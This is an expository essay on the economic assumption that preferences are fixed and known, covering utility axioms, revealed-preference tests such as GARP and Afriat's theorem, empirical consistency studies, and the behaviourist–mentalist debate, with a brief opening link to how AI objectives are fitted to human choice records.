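# Fixed and Known Preferences: An Assumption of Rational Choice and Game Theory, and What It Means for AI Objectives

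## What it means to take preferences as given

Decision theory studies how a person should choose given what they want and believe. Game theory extends the question to situations where each person's result also depends on what others choose. Both fields, like most of economics, assume that people already have preferences. Theorists list the options, assign each person a ranking of them, and work out what someone with that ranking would do. They usually don't ask how people came to have their rankings or whether those rankings will change.

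Taking preferences as given often does no harm. A café owner can estimate how a price rise will affect next week's sales without a theory of why people like coffee. The assumption causes trouble when the thing being studied also affects what people want, as a school or a recommendation algorithm does. Developers who fit an AI system's objective to a record of human choices also take preferences as given, and they usually adopt the economist's mathematics too. The mathematics requires surprisingly few assumptions, and much of what people mean by "fixed and known preferences" is not among them.

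### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose Ruth can have Thai food, pizza, or leftovers for dinner, and she likes Thai best and leftovers least. A *preference relation* records, for any two options, whether Ruth regards the first as at least as good as the second. If Thai is at least as good as pizza for her but pizza is not at least as good as Thai, she strictly prefers Thai. If each is at least as good as the other, she is indifferent between them.

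Theorists usually impose two conditions on the relation. *Completeness* means that, for any two options, Ruth either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if Thai is at least as good as pizza, and pizza is at least as good as leftovers, then Thai is at least as good as leftovers. When the list of options is finite, numbers can represent the relation if and only if it meets both conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. A *utility function* u assigns these numbers so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B.

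The proof is short. Score each option by counting how many options it is at least as good as, itself included. Leftovers get 1, pizza 2 and Thai 3. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is, so A's score can't be lower. If A is strictly better, A's score must be higher, because A's count includes A and B's does not. Completeness rules out any pair that falls under neither heading. (With infinitely many options a further condition is necessary.)

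Any other numbers in the same order, such as 1, 2 and 500, would describe Ruth's ranking as well as 1, 2 and 3 do, which is why economists call this kind of utility *ordinal*. The scores don't measure pleasure, and the size of the gap between two scores means nothing.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She walks into a shop with A, pays to swap it for C, pays again for B, and pays again for A. She now has the stamp she came in with and 30 cents less. But she looks foolish only if she holds the same cyclic ranking throughout. If she had changed her mind about the stamps between swaps, she could have made the same trades with a transitive ranking at every moment. So the argument,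 which is supposed to be about consistency alone, also assumes that her preferences stay fixed.

### How much better

Ordinal utility is not enough to choose between options when there is risk. Suppose the Thai restaurant takes no bookings, and Ruth will go home to leftovers if it is full, whereas she can be certain of getting pizza. If Thai food, pizza and leftovers score 3, 2 and 1, an even chance of a table averages 2, the same as pizza. If they score 500, 2 and 1, it averages 250.5. Both sets of scores fit her ranking, so the ranking alone can't tell us whether she would prefer to risk the Thai restaurant.

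The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, used people's attitudes to gambles to pin the numbers down, an idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had put forward in 1926. Set the utility of the best outcome, Thai, at 1 and the worst, leftovers, at 0. Then ask Ruth how likely a table would have to be for her to be indifferent between trying her luck and taking the pizza. Suppose she answers 70%. The expected utility of a lottery L, which yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, is

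EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The expected utility of walking to the restaurant is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Ruth is indifferent between that gamble and the pizza, so the pizza also has utility 0.7. She should therefore take the pizza if the chance of a table is 50% and try the restaurant if it is 90%. This calculation requires that leftovers be the same outcome whether she went straight home or walked back from a full restaurant. If the wasted walk would spoil her evening, that is a fourth outcome and needs its own utility.

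The case for Ruth judging gambles by their averages comes from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which places conditions on her ranking of lotteries as well as meals. The ranking must be complete and transitive. It must also satisfy *continuity*, meaning that if pizza ranks between Thai and leftovers, some lottery between Thai and leftovers is exactly as good as pizza. Finally, it must satisfy *independence*, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, mixing each with the same chance of some third thing does not reverse the order. The theorem also treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall chances. A ranking meets these conditions if and only if it orders lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

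That function is unique up to scale and origin, which means that multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. If leftovers are 20 and Thai is 120, pizza is 90, which is still seven tenths of the way from leftovers to Thai. But 90 is three quarters of 120, so the utilities don't justify the claim that pizza is "70% as good" as Thai. They also don't show whether one person likes a dinner more than another person does. Ruth's brother might be indifferent at 70% too, but consider Thai food only the least bad of three dull dinners.

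Both added conditions have critics. Many people would say that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10, which conflicts with continuity, though the same people will cross a road, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill. The case against independence is stronger. The best-known counterexample comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's decision-theory entry presents it as a draw from 100 tickets. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many take the certain money. They then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many switch to the $2,500. The second pair is the first with a $2,400 prize removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, so independence requires the same choice each time. No utility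 function fits both answers, and for people who choose this way, a number like Ruth's 0.7 may depend on which gambles the interviewer used.

### How economists came to start from given wants

Economists started from given wants before the theorem existed. Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist around 1900, defended the practice as a crude but convenient way to get utility theory started. Utility then still mostly meant pleasure. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure, and argued that economists should only compare better and worse. That made preference the basic notion and utility just a description of it. Robbins (1932), a book-length essay, then built the assumption into the definition of economics as the study of behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Economics, in this view, "takes the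 ends as given in scales of relative valuation", and does not ask whether they are noble or base. Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins’s Essay on the Nature and Significance*, calls this still the most widely used definition of economics, and notes that Robbins's own footnote to it cites mainly Austrian writers. In the decades after Robbins's essay, taking preferences as given became something close to doctrine.

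Robbins thought that ends taken as given could still change, though. He imagines a community of pleasure-seekers who hear a preacher like Savonarola, the Florentine friar, and turn ascetic. Vineyard rents fall, rents rise for quarries that supply church stone, and economic analysis applies as well as before. Elsewhere he invents a researcher named Blank, who finds in 1907–8 that the elasticity of demand for herring is 1.3, meaning that a 1% rise in price cuts sales by about 1.3%. Robbins sees no reason to expect that figure to last, because demand for herring depends on fashion, on what other foods are available, on discoveries in cookery, and even on the buyers' theology. He argues that such varied influences are unlikely to produce any regularity worth calling a law. This is a decent argument for leaving the origins of wants out of economics, but it is also an argument against treating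 particular wants as constant, as many later models do.

### Four assumptions in one phrase

Calling preferences "given" can mean at least four things: that they exist before the choice, that they come from outside the model, that they do not change, or that someone knows them. Writers easily switch between these meanings.

Taking preferences as given includes assuming that they exist before the choice. Ruth may rank Thai above pizza all week, whether or not anyone asks, or she may have no view until she is standing in the street and forms one on the spot. Psychologists call the second kind of preference *constructed*. The completeness condition tends to hide the difference, because a theorist who assumes it has already filled in every comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes several kinds of gaps in a ranking. Some have only one possible resolution,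 so there is a preference for reflection or better information to uncover. Others could be resolved in several ways. Some may have no resolution at all, such as whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza is worse than the extinction of the giant panda. When a gap could be resolved in several ways, an observer who treats the eventual choice as evidence of an earlier preference is mistaken, because there was no such preference.

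Whether preferences are *exogenous* or *endogenous* depends more on the model than on the person. They are exogenous if the model takes them as an input, and endogenous if the choices, institutions or other people in the model shape them. All tastes have causes. Ruth, for example, may love Thai food because her mother cooked it. A model of Friday dinners can treat that taste as exogenous, while a model of how families pass on tastes has to treat it as endogenous. Preferences of either kind can change or last. The ascetics' new wants are exogenous in Robbins's story and have just changed completely, while Ruth's taste may have stayed the same since she was ten, even though it is endogenous in the family model.

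A claim that preferences do not change must specify which preferences, and over what period. If Ruth hears that the Thai restaurant is packed and goes for pizza instead, her preference between *plans* has changed, but her ranking of *meals* has not. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues observe in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action allow preferences to change only in this way, as a result of changed beliefs. They want models to allow other changes too, such as those that follow when an unforeseen possibility turns up. By contrast, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much of what looks like a change in taste is not one. Stable preferences can also favor different meals on different days. If Ruth has wanted since Monday to eat Thai on Friday and pizza on Saturday, her ranking of dated meals has not changed.

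When preferences are assumed to be known, it matters who knows them. Ruth may know her own ranking when an economist or her dinner companion does not, and her behaviour may not reveal it to them. An onlooker who sees her set off for the restaurant can't tell whether she likes Thai food very much or just expects a free table. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that preferences can in principle determine both a person's probabilities and their utilities, but his theorem requires a ranking of every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. Many of those assignments, such as a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, don't correspond to anything a person could do.

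The theorems supply none of these four assumptions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result concerns a single ranking of a single set of lotteries, without reference to time or to what caused the ranking. If Ruth prefers Thai to pizza on Friday and pizza to Thai on Saturday, her new ranking can satisfy the same axioms as the old one and have its own utility function. The same is true if her tastes change every day. The nearest thing to a stability condition is Savage's requirement that the ranking of outcomes be the same in every state of the world, but this applies to possible states considered at one time, not to preferences over time.

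When a person's ranking changes, the utilities before and after no longer share a common scale. Friday's utility function and Saturday's each have an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero, so adding one to the other makes no more sense than adding Ruth's utility to her brother's. Totaling a person's satisfaction across a change of preferences requires an extra assumption that the axioms do not provide.

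### Revealed preferences and stable preferences

A preference can be both "revealed" and "stable", though people sometimes treat the two as alternatives. A *revealed* preference is one that an observer ascribes to a person based on what they choose from the available options. It contrasts with a *stated* preference, which comes from what the person says they want. Some economists treat choices as evidence of a preference, and others treat the pattern of choice as all that "preference" means. On both readings, "revealed" concerns how preference relates to choice, while *stable* means that the preference lasts over time. If Ruth has said for ten years that she prefers pizza to leftovers, her preference is stated and probably stable. An impulse purchase may reveal a preference that is gone by the next morning.

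The two ideas are connected, however, because an observer can learn little about someone's preferences without assuming that they stay fixed. If Ruth picks Thai from the three options, her choice reveals at most that Thai is at least as good for her as each of the others. It doesn't reveal how she ranks pizza against leftovers. To learn that, the observer has to wait for an evening when the Thai restaurant is closed, and can combine the two observations into one ranking only by assuming that her tastes didn't change in between. The calibration requires the same assumption over a shorter period. An interviewer who closes in on 70% by trying 50%, then 90%, then 60% is relying on Ruth not to change her mind during the interview.

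Suppose Ruth takes Thai over pizza one Friday and pizza over Thai the next, with both available each time. We can't tell from these two choices whether she is indifferent, her ranking has changed, or she doesn't choose by a ranking at all. The economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 programme to rebuild demand theory on choices alone pools choices from different occasions, and so does GARP, the later no-cycles test for purchases. When a shopper's purchases fail such a test, that counts against the combined assumption that the shopper has one ranking, keeps it for the whole period, and follows it in every purchase.

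## How choices are tested for a stable preference

Suppose Ruth spends $10 a week on rice and lentils. In the first week rice costs $1 a kilo and lentils cost $2, and she buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of lentils. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of lentils. If Ruth always prefers more food to less, no single ranking of baskets can explain both purchases.

In the first week, the basket with more rice would have cost 4 × $1 + 2 × $2 = $8. Ruth could have bought it and had $2 left for more food, so she must strictly prefer the basket with more lentils. In the second week, the basket with more lentils would have cost $8, but she spent $10 on the one with more rice, so she must strictly prefer that one instead. Economists test for a stable preference by looking for contradictions of this kind, usually in records with more goods and purchases.

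### From Samuelson to GARP

One basket is *revealed preferred* to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more. It is *strictly* revealed preferred if the other cost less. Samuelson's 1938 condition, the weak axiom, rules out contradictory choices between two baskets. If Ruth's purchases reveal that she prefers A to B, her other purchases must not reveal that she prefers B to A.

With two goods this is enough, but with three or more, a person's choices can form a longer cycle. Suppose Ruth has $2 to spend each time she shops. First she buys a kilo of rice for $2 when lentils cost $1 and oats $3. Next she buys a kilo of lentils for $2 when oats cost $1 and rice $3. Then she buys a kilo of oats for $2 when rice costs $1 and lentils $3. Any two of these purchases are consistent with a stable preference, but all three together imply that she prefers rice to lentils, lentils to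 oats, and oats to rice.

The strong axiom, which Hendrik Houthakker added in 1950, rules out these longer cycles too. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, point out that both economists assumed an observer who knows everything the person would buy at any prices and income. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked with what researchers actually have, which is a finite list of prices and purchases. Hal Varian gave Afriat's condition its present name in 1982, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP:

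If basket A is revealed preferred to basket B, directly or through a chain of other baskets, then B is not strictly revealed preferred to A.

GARP is slightly more lenient than the strong axiom because it allows an indifferent shopper to buy A one day and B the next when the two cost the same on both days.

### Why a pass guarantees that some utility function fits

By Afriat's theorem, a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some increasing, continuous and concave utility function fits it. A function fits if each basket the person bought has at least as much utility as any other they could have afforded that day. Requiring the function to be increasing rules out one that gives every basket the same utility, which would fit any record.

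One direction is easy to prove. If a utility function fits the choices, utility can't rise along a chain of revealed preferences from A to B, so A has at least as much utility as B. B therefore can't also be strictly revealed preferred to A, because B would then have more utility than A.

The other direction is more surprising, and the proof works by building the function. Write pₜ·x for what basket x costs at the prices of week t, and xₜ for the basket the person bought that week. The *Afriat inequalities* require a number Uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each week such that, for every pair of weeks s and t,

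Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

Uₜ is the utility of week t's basket, and λₜ is the utility of one more dollar that week. The bracket is how much more week s's basket would have cost. With a concave utility function, extra dollars never become more valuable as spending rises, so the utility of xₛ can exceed that of xₜ by at most λₜ times the extra cost.

The inequalities for Ruth's two weeks have no solution. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost $2 less than the one she bought, so the inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is false when both λs are positive.

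Now suppose that in the second week she had bought 2 kilos of rice and 6 of lentils, again for $10. The first week's basket was still available for $8, so she prefers the new one. But the new one would have cost $14 in the first week, so nothing contradicts this, and GARP holds. The numbers U₁ = −2, U₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy the inequalities. To turn them into a utility function for every basket, compute Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) for each week and take the smallest result. For r kilos of rice and l kilos of lentils, that is

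U(r, l) = the smaller of (r + 2l − 12) and (2r + l − 10)

In the first week Ruth can afford only baskets with r + 2l ≤ 10, so none scores above −2, the score of the basket she chose. In the second week no basket she can afford scores above 0, and hers scores 0. The same reasoning works for any number of weeks. Any basket affordable in week t scores at most Uₜ, and the inequalities ensure that xₜ scores exactly Uₜ.

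Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) show in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that such numbers always exist when choices satisfy GARP. They start with baskets that no other basket beats and give them a utility of 0 and a λ of 1. Then they work down the ranking, setting each new utility low enough and each new λ high enough to satisfy the inequalities with the baskets above. This method would fail if there were a cycle, because the baskets in it could not be put in order.

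The resulting utility function is only one of many that fit Ruth's purchases. A record of purchases usually only puts bounds on a person's indifference curves, and with few purchases the bounds can be very wide (Crawford and De Rock, 2013, *Empirical Revealed Preference*). So an economist can't tell from a pass what Ruth's utility function is, or whether she has anything like one in her head.

### Measuring how badly a record fails

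A record of purchases either passes or fails GARP, and one small inconsistency in a hundred purchases is enough to fail. Afriat also proposed the usual measure of how serious a failure is, the *efficiency index*, often called the CCEI. It is the largest fraction e for which some well-behaved utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as everything costing up to e times what the person spent. A record that passes GARP scores 1.

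Ruth's original two weeks score 0.8. If we compare each purchase only with baskets costing $8 or less, she can value the two baskets equally. For example, if her utility is r × l, both baskets give her 8, which is the most she could have got for $8 in either week. She spent $10 each week, so she wasted a fifth of her money. At any fraction above 0.8, her choices again imply that she strictly prefers each basket to the other.

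The Houtman–Maks index instead measures the largest share of purchases that pass the test together, which is half for Ruth. The money-pump index adds up the money a trader could extract from the cycle, as in the stamp collector example. For Ruth, this is $4 out of $20, because she twice passed up a $2 saving.

### What happens if tastes can change

So far we have assumed that Ruth has the same ranking in both weeks. Suppose instead that in the first week she wants to spend a fifth of her money on rice and the rest on lentils, whatever they cost, and in the second week she wants the reverse. Maximizing the utility function r^0.2 × l^0.8 gives exactly her first purchase, and maximizing r^0.8 × l^0.2 gives exactly her second. She wasted nothing in either week, although her efficiency index is still 0.8.

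A single purchase always passes the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), because there is no other purchase for it to contradict. If an economist allows a new utility function for every purchase, then any record of purchases passes, and nothing a person buys could count against the theory.

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) prove in *Prices versus preferences* that fixed preferences plus one changing taste can usually explain any finite record of choices. In their model, a person has a fixed base utility function plus a term for one good, whose weight can change from period to period. If the person buys a different amount of that good each period, some set of weights always fits the record. A stronger taste for rice works like a discount on rice. Ruth's choices fit the model if, in the second week, she would pay a little over $1 more per kilo than she would have with her earlier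 tastes.

Adams and colleagues therefore ask how small a change in taste could explain the record of purchases. They apply this to British tobacco purchases since 1980 and find that tastes shifted away from tobacco more among better-educated groups. That seems a sensible use of the method, but the result assumes that other tastes stayed the same and that the taste for tobacco changed no more than was needed to explain the purchases, and we can't confirm either assumption from the data.

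A failure alone doesn't show that tastes changed, because it can have other causes. Ruth may have misread a price or grabbed the wrong bag, or the researcher may have recorded the wrong quantity. Goods that come only in whole units can also cause a failure. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a person who buys one unit of the first good when the prices are 3 and 2, and one unit of the second when they are 2 and 3. These choices fail GARP, but both are optimal if the person can afford only one item and wants as many items as possible. This problem doesn't arise if the person can spend the change on something divisible.

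Researchers who fit demand equations face a similar problem. Chalfant and Alston, who looked at whether Americans and Australians had lost their taste for red meat, warn that a badly specified equation can indicate changed tastes "where none have occurred". They instead used revealed preference, which doesn't require choosing an equation.

### Why a pass may mean little

In the version of Ruth's shopping that passed the test, she bought 2 kilos of rice and 4 of lentils in the first week, then 2 of rice and 6 of lentils in the second. These purchases could also reflect a change of taste. She would have bought exactly these baskets if she had wanted to spend 20% of her money on rice in the first week and 40% in the second.

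Passing the test is stronger evidence of a stable preference when it was easier to fail. If prices stay the same while Ruth's income doubles, she can't fail, because she couldn't have afforded the second basket before. When prices swap, as in the example, she can fail, but a third of each week's budget line lies within the other week's budget, and failing requires a choice from both thirds. A shopper who picked a random point on each line would do that only one time in nine, and would otherwise appear to have a stable preference.

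A test's *power* is its ability to catch behaviour that doesn't come from a fixed ranking. The most popular way to measure it is to simulate random shoppers on the budgets that people actually faced. Crawford and De Rock also describe a simple correction, from the game theorist Reinhard Selten, which takes the share of people who pass and subtracts the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. If 95% of real shoppers passed Ruth's test, the corrected score would be only about 0.06.

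### What people do in experiments and supermarkets

In experiments, where researchers set the prices and can make the budgets cross often, most people violate GARP. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reanalyses a portfolio experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three goods 50 times at varying prices. Only 20 people (13%) satisfied GARP across all 50 choices. The mean efficiency index was 0.87, but the paper cites evidence that this index is very sensitive to how an experiment is designed.

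The theory can still help predict people's choices when those choices fail GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev further trained Chronos-2, Amazon's general-purpose forecasting model, on 40,000 simulated consumers who all satisfied GARP. Its errors in predicting the real participants' next choice fell by 31%, and its errors over longer horizons by 17–18%. The comparison is with the model before this training, so some of the gain may come just from learning how budgets work.

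*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people who choose consistently in an experiment are also consistent when they shop. The study used two years of monthly meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Each customer also made 22 choices about dividing tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out.

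| | Token experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 22 | 24 months |
| Satisfied GARP | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Mean efficiency index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Random choosers scoring above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |

The averages are nearly the same, but a person's score in one setting did not predict their score in the other. If the index measured a general tendency to have stable preferences and act on them, there should have been some correlation. Among 302 other customers who did three experimental tasks, the correlations between tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41, so consistency does carry over somewhat between similar-looking tasks. (Whether people's attitudes to risk themselves stay the same is a separate question, which requires repeated measurements.)

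Chen and colleagues also tested whether changing tastes caused the supermarket failures. They scored a customer's purchases in two seasons separately and then together. If one utility function fits both seasons, pooling them should barely lower the score. But longer records are more likely to fail even when tastes are stable, so they compared the drop with the drop from splitting the same months at random. Pooling spring with fall lowered the score by 0.012, compared with 0.009 for random splits. They also found statistically significant differences between spring and winter, between meal times and other times of day, and between discounted and full-price purchases, but not between 2019 and 2020 or between working days and days off.

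This is better evidence of changing preferences than a GARP failure alone, because it shows when the preferences differ. But the extra drops are only 0.002 to 0.005, small next to an average shortfall of about 0.05. Customers' tastes also may not have changed in spring. Chen and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that vegetables are fresher then, and a stable preference for fresh vegetables would produce the same purchases.

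The experiment was short, but it has the same ambiguity. Participants' mean index rose from 0.967 in the first half of the choices to 0.981 in the second, and a similar pooling test found different preferences in the two halves. The participants may have been making fewer mistakes or working out what they wanted.

### Comparing singles with couples

Economists who study families often assume that people have the same preferences whether they are single or in a couple, because surveys usually record only what a household buys in total. In *It's complicated*, Hubner (2026) tests this assumption with household panels from the Netherlands, Russia and Spain. He asks whether the couples' purchases could come from efficient bargaining between men and women whose preferences are distributed like those of the single men and single women. He doesn't follow anyone into or out of a relationship.

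To keep the test manageable, Hubner looks at three goods over three periods and sorts households by which baskets they revealed preferred to which. A single person can show 64 possible patterns and a couple 512, which gives about 2.1 million combinations of a couple, a single man and a single woman. Only 2,996 of these are compatible with the couple having the two singles' preferences. Hubner then tests whether any mixture of the 2,996 could produce the patterns in the data.

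Hubner's test clearly rejects stable preferences between singles and couples in the Dutch panel, which has 605 couples and 463 singles (the p-value is 0.000). It also rejects them in Russia and Spain, but the evidence there is weaker. Only two of the ten Russian comparisons reject at the 5% level, although seven of nine do when he compares people of similar ages. Four of the ten Spanish comparisons reject at that level, but each has between 4 and 15 single people, which is very few for estimating a distribution.

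Even the Dutch result doesn't show that living with someone changes what a person wants. Hubner acknowledges that people with certain tastes may be more likely to want or find a partner, in which case singles and couples would differ even if nobody's tastes changed. His test for stability across relationships also assumes that each person's preferences stay the same over the three periods.

### Differences that the tests miss

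GARP uses only prices and quantities, so the result is the same whether two receipts come from one person at different times or from two people. How well the test distinguishes between households is therefore some evidence of how well it detects changes in one person's tastes.

Testing pooled purchases against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is a poor way to detect differences in preferences when only two households are compared at a time. Seror (2026), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, studied the monthly purchases of 480 American households in 379 food categories over 26 months. When he pooled samples of purchases from two households, the combined purchases satisfied GARP 99% of the time on average. He then repeatedly sorted samples from all the households into groups so that each group's pooled purchases satisfied GARP. Two households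 landed in the same group only 37% of the time. Many pairs that looked compatible on their own could not both be grouped with the same other households.

Seror studies differences between households and assumes that each household's preferences are stable. But his 99% figure suggests that if a household switched to another household's tastes from one month to the next, a test on those two months would usually miss the change.

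Recording purchases across more goods can make the test easier to pass. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that, for a fixed number of purchases and as long as relative prices keep varying, the share of all possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. A cycle requires at least one basket weighted heavily towards goods that were cheap on another occasion. A random shopper who spreads money over many goods will rarely choose such a basket, for much the same reason that a thousand coin flips rarely come up 60% heads.

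Random behaviour can usually pass the test even when the number of goods is quite small. In simulations with price variation based on grocery data from Denver, more than 90% of random behaviour passed a test with ten purchases once there were nine goods. With fifty purchases, the share reached 95% by twenty goods. Real shoppers whose tastes change don't choose at random, so these figures aren't the odds of missing a real change, but they do show that a pass on a long shopping list rules out little.

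Researchers can make the test harder to pass by grouping goods. They might assume, for example, that how someone ranks different fruits doesn't depend on how much meat they buy, and then require GARP to hold within each group as well as overall. With 24 goods and ten purchases, Crawford and Tian find that almost all random behaviour passes the ordinary test, but at most 7% passes when the goods are in six groups of four. However, grouping adds an assumption about preferences, so someone who wants lemons only when they are having fish may fail the grouped test even if their ranking has never changed.

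## Whether a preference is a pattern of choice or a state of mind

Suppose a year of Ruth's dinners fits one ranking, with Thai food above pizza. Economists would say that she prefers Thai, but they disagree about what that means. *Behaviourists* about preference mean only that Ruth chooses Thai, or would choose it, when she could have either. They take this pattern of choice to be the preference itself. *Mentalists* mean that something in her mind, together with her beliefs, helps cause her to choose Thai. They treat her choices as evidence of the preference, much as a high temperature is evidence of an infection.

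The behaviourist claim applies only to the word "preference" as economists use it. An economist who accepts the claim can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean that she likes it more, as Beck points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024). Behavioural economists, despite their name, study the psychology behind choices, and many reject behaviourism.

### The case for leaving the mind out

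The best-known recent defence of behaviourism is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). Dietrich and List, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), find three claims in it: that economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices, that two theories that imply the same choices have the same content, and that a theory should represent people's choices, ideally by showing that they maximize something.

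Gul and Pesendorfer argue that brain scientists take no position on whether a shopper's purchases contain cycles, so no brain scan can refute an economist who says there are none. A post on Econlib (2006) answers that psychologists, unlike brain scientists, can contradict economists, because psychologists and economists both study mental states, such as how likely someone thinks an event is. Dietrich and List also agree that economists needn't explain choices in terms of neurons, but they don't think this means economists should ignore minds.

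The game theorist Ken Binmore defends behaviourism by warning against what he calls the causal utility fallacy, the mistake of saying that Ruth chooses Thai because it has more utility for her. In his view, the economist gave Thai the higher number because she chooses it. The theory doesn't require anyone to calculate utilities over dinner, so critics can't refute it by pointing out that nobody does.

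*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) gives a more practical reason to treat preferences as patterns of choice. Economists then don't have to explain how the mind produces choices. Some choices are habits, others follow an impulse or hours of thought, and psychologists disagree about how they work. The same mathematics applies to any consistent chooser, and researchers have even fitted the theory to rats and pigeons.

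Beck replies that a mentalist account can be just as general. *Functionalists* hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it consists of. A functionalist can say that something in Ruth makes her choose Thai without saying what that something is.

The rule about evidence is the weakest of the three claims. Dietrich and List compare economists to archaeologists, who have only pots and ruins as evidence but theorize about how people lived. Evidence that one generation can't get may also be available to the next, as happened when microscopes improved. *How mindless is standard economics really?* (Schipper 2009) adds that ordinary economists already use evidence other than choices, because their theories have content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

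### One choice, several possible wants

The philosopher Daniel Hausman is among those who argue against behaviourism from the role of belief:

1. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, people who choose alike have the same preferences.
2. What people choose depends on what they believe as well as on what they want.
3. People who want different things can therefore choose alike, if their beliefs also differ.
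4. So a preference is not only a pattern of choice.

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, gives the example of two men who go to the same pizzeria, Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best. Tony would rather go to Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed.

Ruth's trip to the Thai restaurant is ambiguous in the same way. She may like pizza (a utility of 0.7) and think she has an 80% chance of getting a table, or she may not like it much (0.3) and think her chance is only 40%.

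Watching more of a person's choices doesn't always reveal the state of mind behind them. Suppose Ruth is indifferent between winning $10 if it rains and winning $10 if it stays dry. She may think the probability of rain is one half. Or she may think it is one third and find money twice as useful on wet days, when she needs a taxi. Since ⅓ × 2 = ⅔ × 1, she would rank every bet on the weather the same way in both cases. Savage's method would put her probability of rain at one half, but only because it assumes that money is equally useful to her in any weather.

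A behaviourist can count beliefs among the circumstances of a choice. Tony's preference for Vesuvio then means that he would go there if he believed both places were open. Guala thinks this is sensible but defeats the behaviourist's purpose of avoiding psychological concepts. Behaviourists can't easily reduce beliefs to behaviour, because observers can infer beliefs from behaviour only if they already know what the person wants.

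Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of the objection. She argues that economists must describe options to fit what the chooser believes, but can still treat the preference as choice. In one of her examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. Sam chose what he took to be avocado, and we can say so without knowing why he wanted it. This seems a reasonable defence of the behaviourist account of preference, but it gives up Gul and Pesendorfer's rule about evidence, since the easiest way to learn what Sam believed is to ask him. The problem is smaller for supermarket purchases, where shoppers usually know what they are buying.

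### The last apple

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described a different difficulty in 1993. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the basket and politely takes nothing. If there were two, she would take one. Judged by her choices, she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second, which violates the weak axiom. But she likes apples and doesn't like to take the last one, so she can make both choices without changing her mind or making a mistake.

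In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine changes what the guest believes about the host, so Thoma's rule about beliefs covers this case. The apple example is harder because the guest may know the same things about her host whatever the options are.

The usual reply is to describe the options in more detail. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of several apples" become different options, and the guest ranks taking one of several apples first, taking no apple second, and taking the last apple third. Critics worry that an economist could explain away any inconsistency this way.

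Whether that is true depends on how finely the economist divides the options. Suppose the guest attends ten dinners, five with one apple left and five with several, and at each either takes an apple or doesn't. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records. Leaving indifference aside, only two fit a stable ranking of "apple" and "nothing", namely always taking one and never taking one. If the economist counts the last apple as a separate option, four records fit, so the theory still rules out 1,020. If the economist counts the apple at each dinner as a separate option, all 1,024 fit, so the theory doesn't rule out any.

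Very fine descriptions also create a problem for behaviourists in particular. If every option includes the menu it came from, nobody can choose between "an apple from a basket of two" and "nothing from a basket of one", because the two options never appear on the same menu. A preference between them therefore can't consist in what the guest would choose. A mentalist can at least make sense of such a preference, since the guest might be pleased to find a second apple.

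Economists therefore need a rule for which details to include. Thoma proposes including any feature the chooser perceives if her choice depends on whether she believes it is present. Beck objects that such a feature affects the choice because the chooser's motives respond to it, so Thoma's rule still relies on preferences as states of mind. But an experimenter could learn that being the last apple matters by varying the number of apples, without any theory of politeness. Beck's objection has more force when nobody has varied the feature. For example, knowing that the guest left the last apple to be polite helps predict whether she will take the last chair.

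### Choosing against one's own interests

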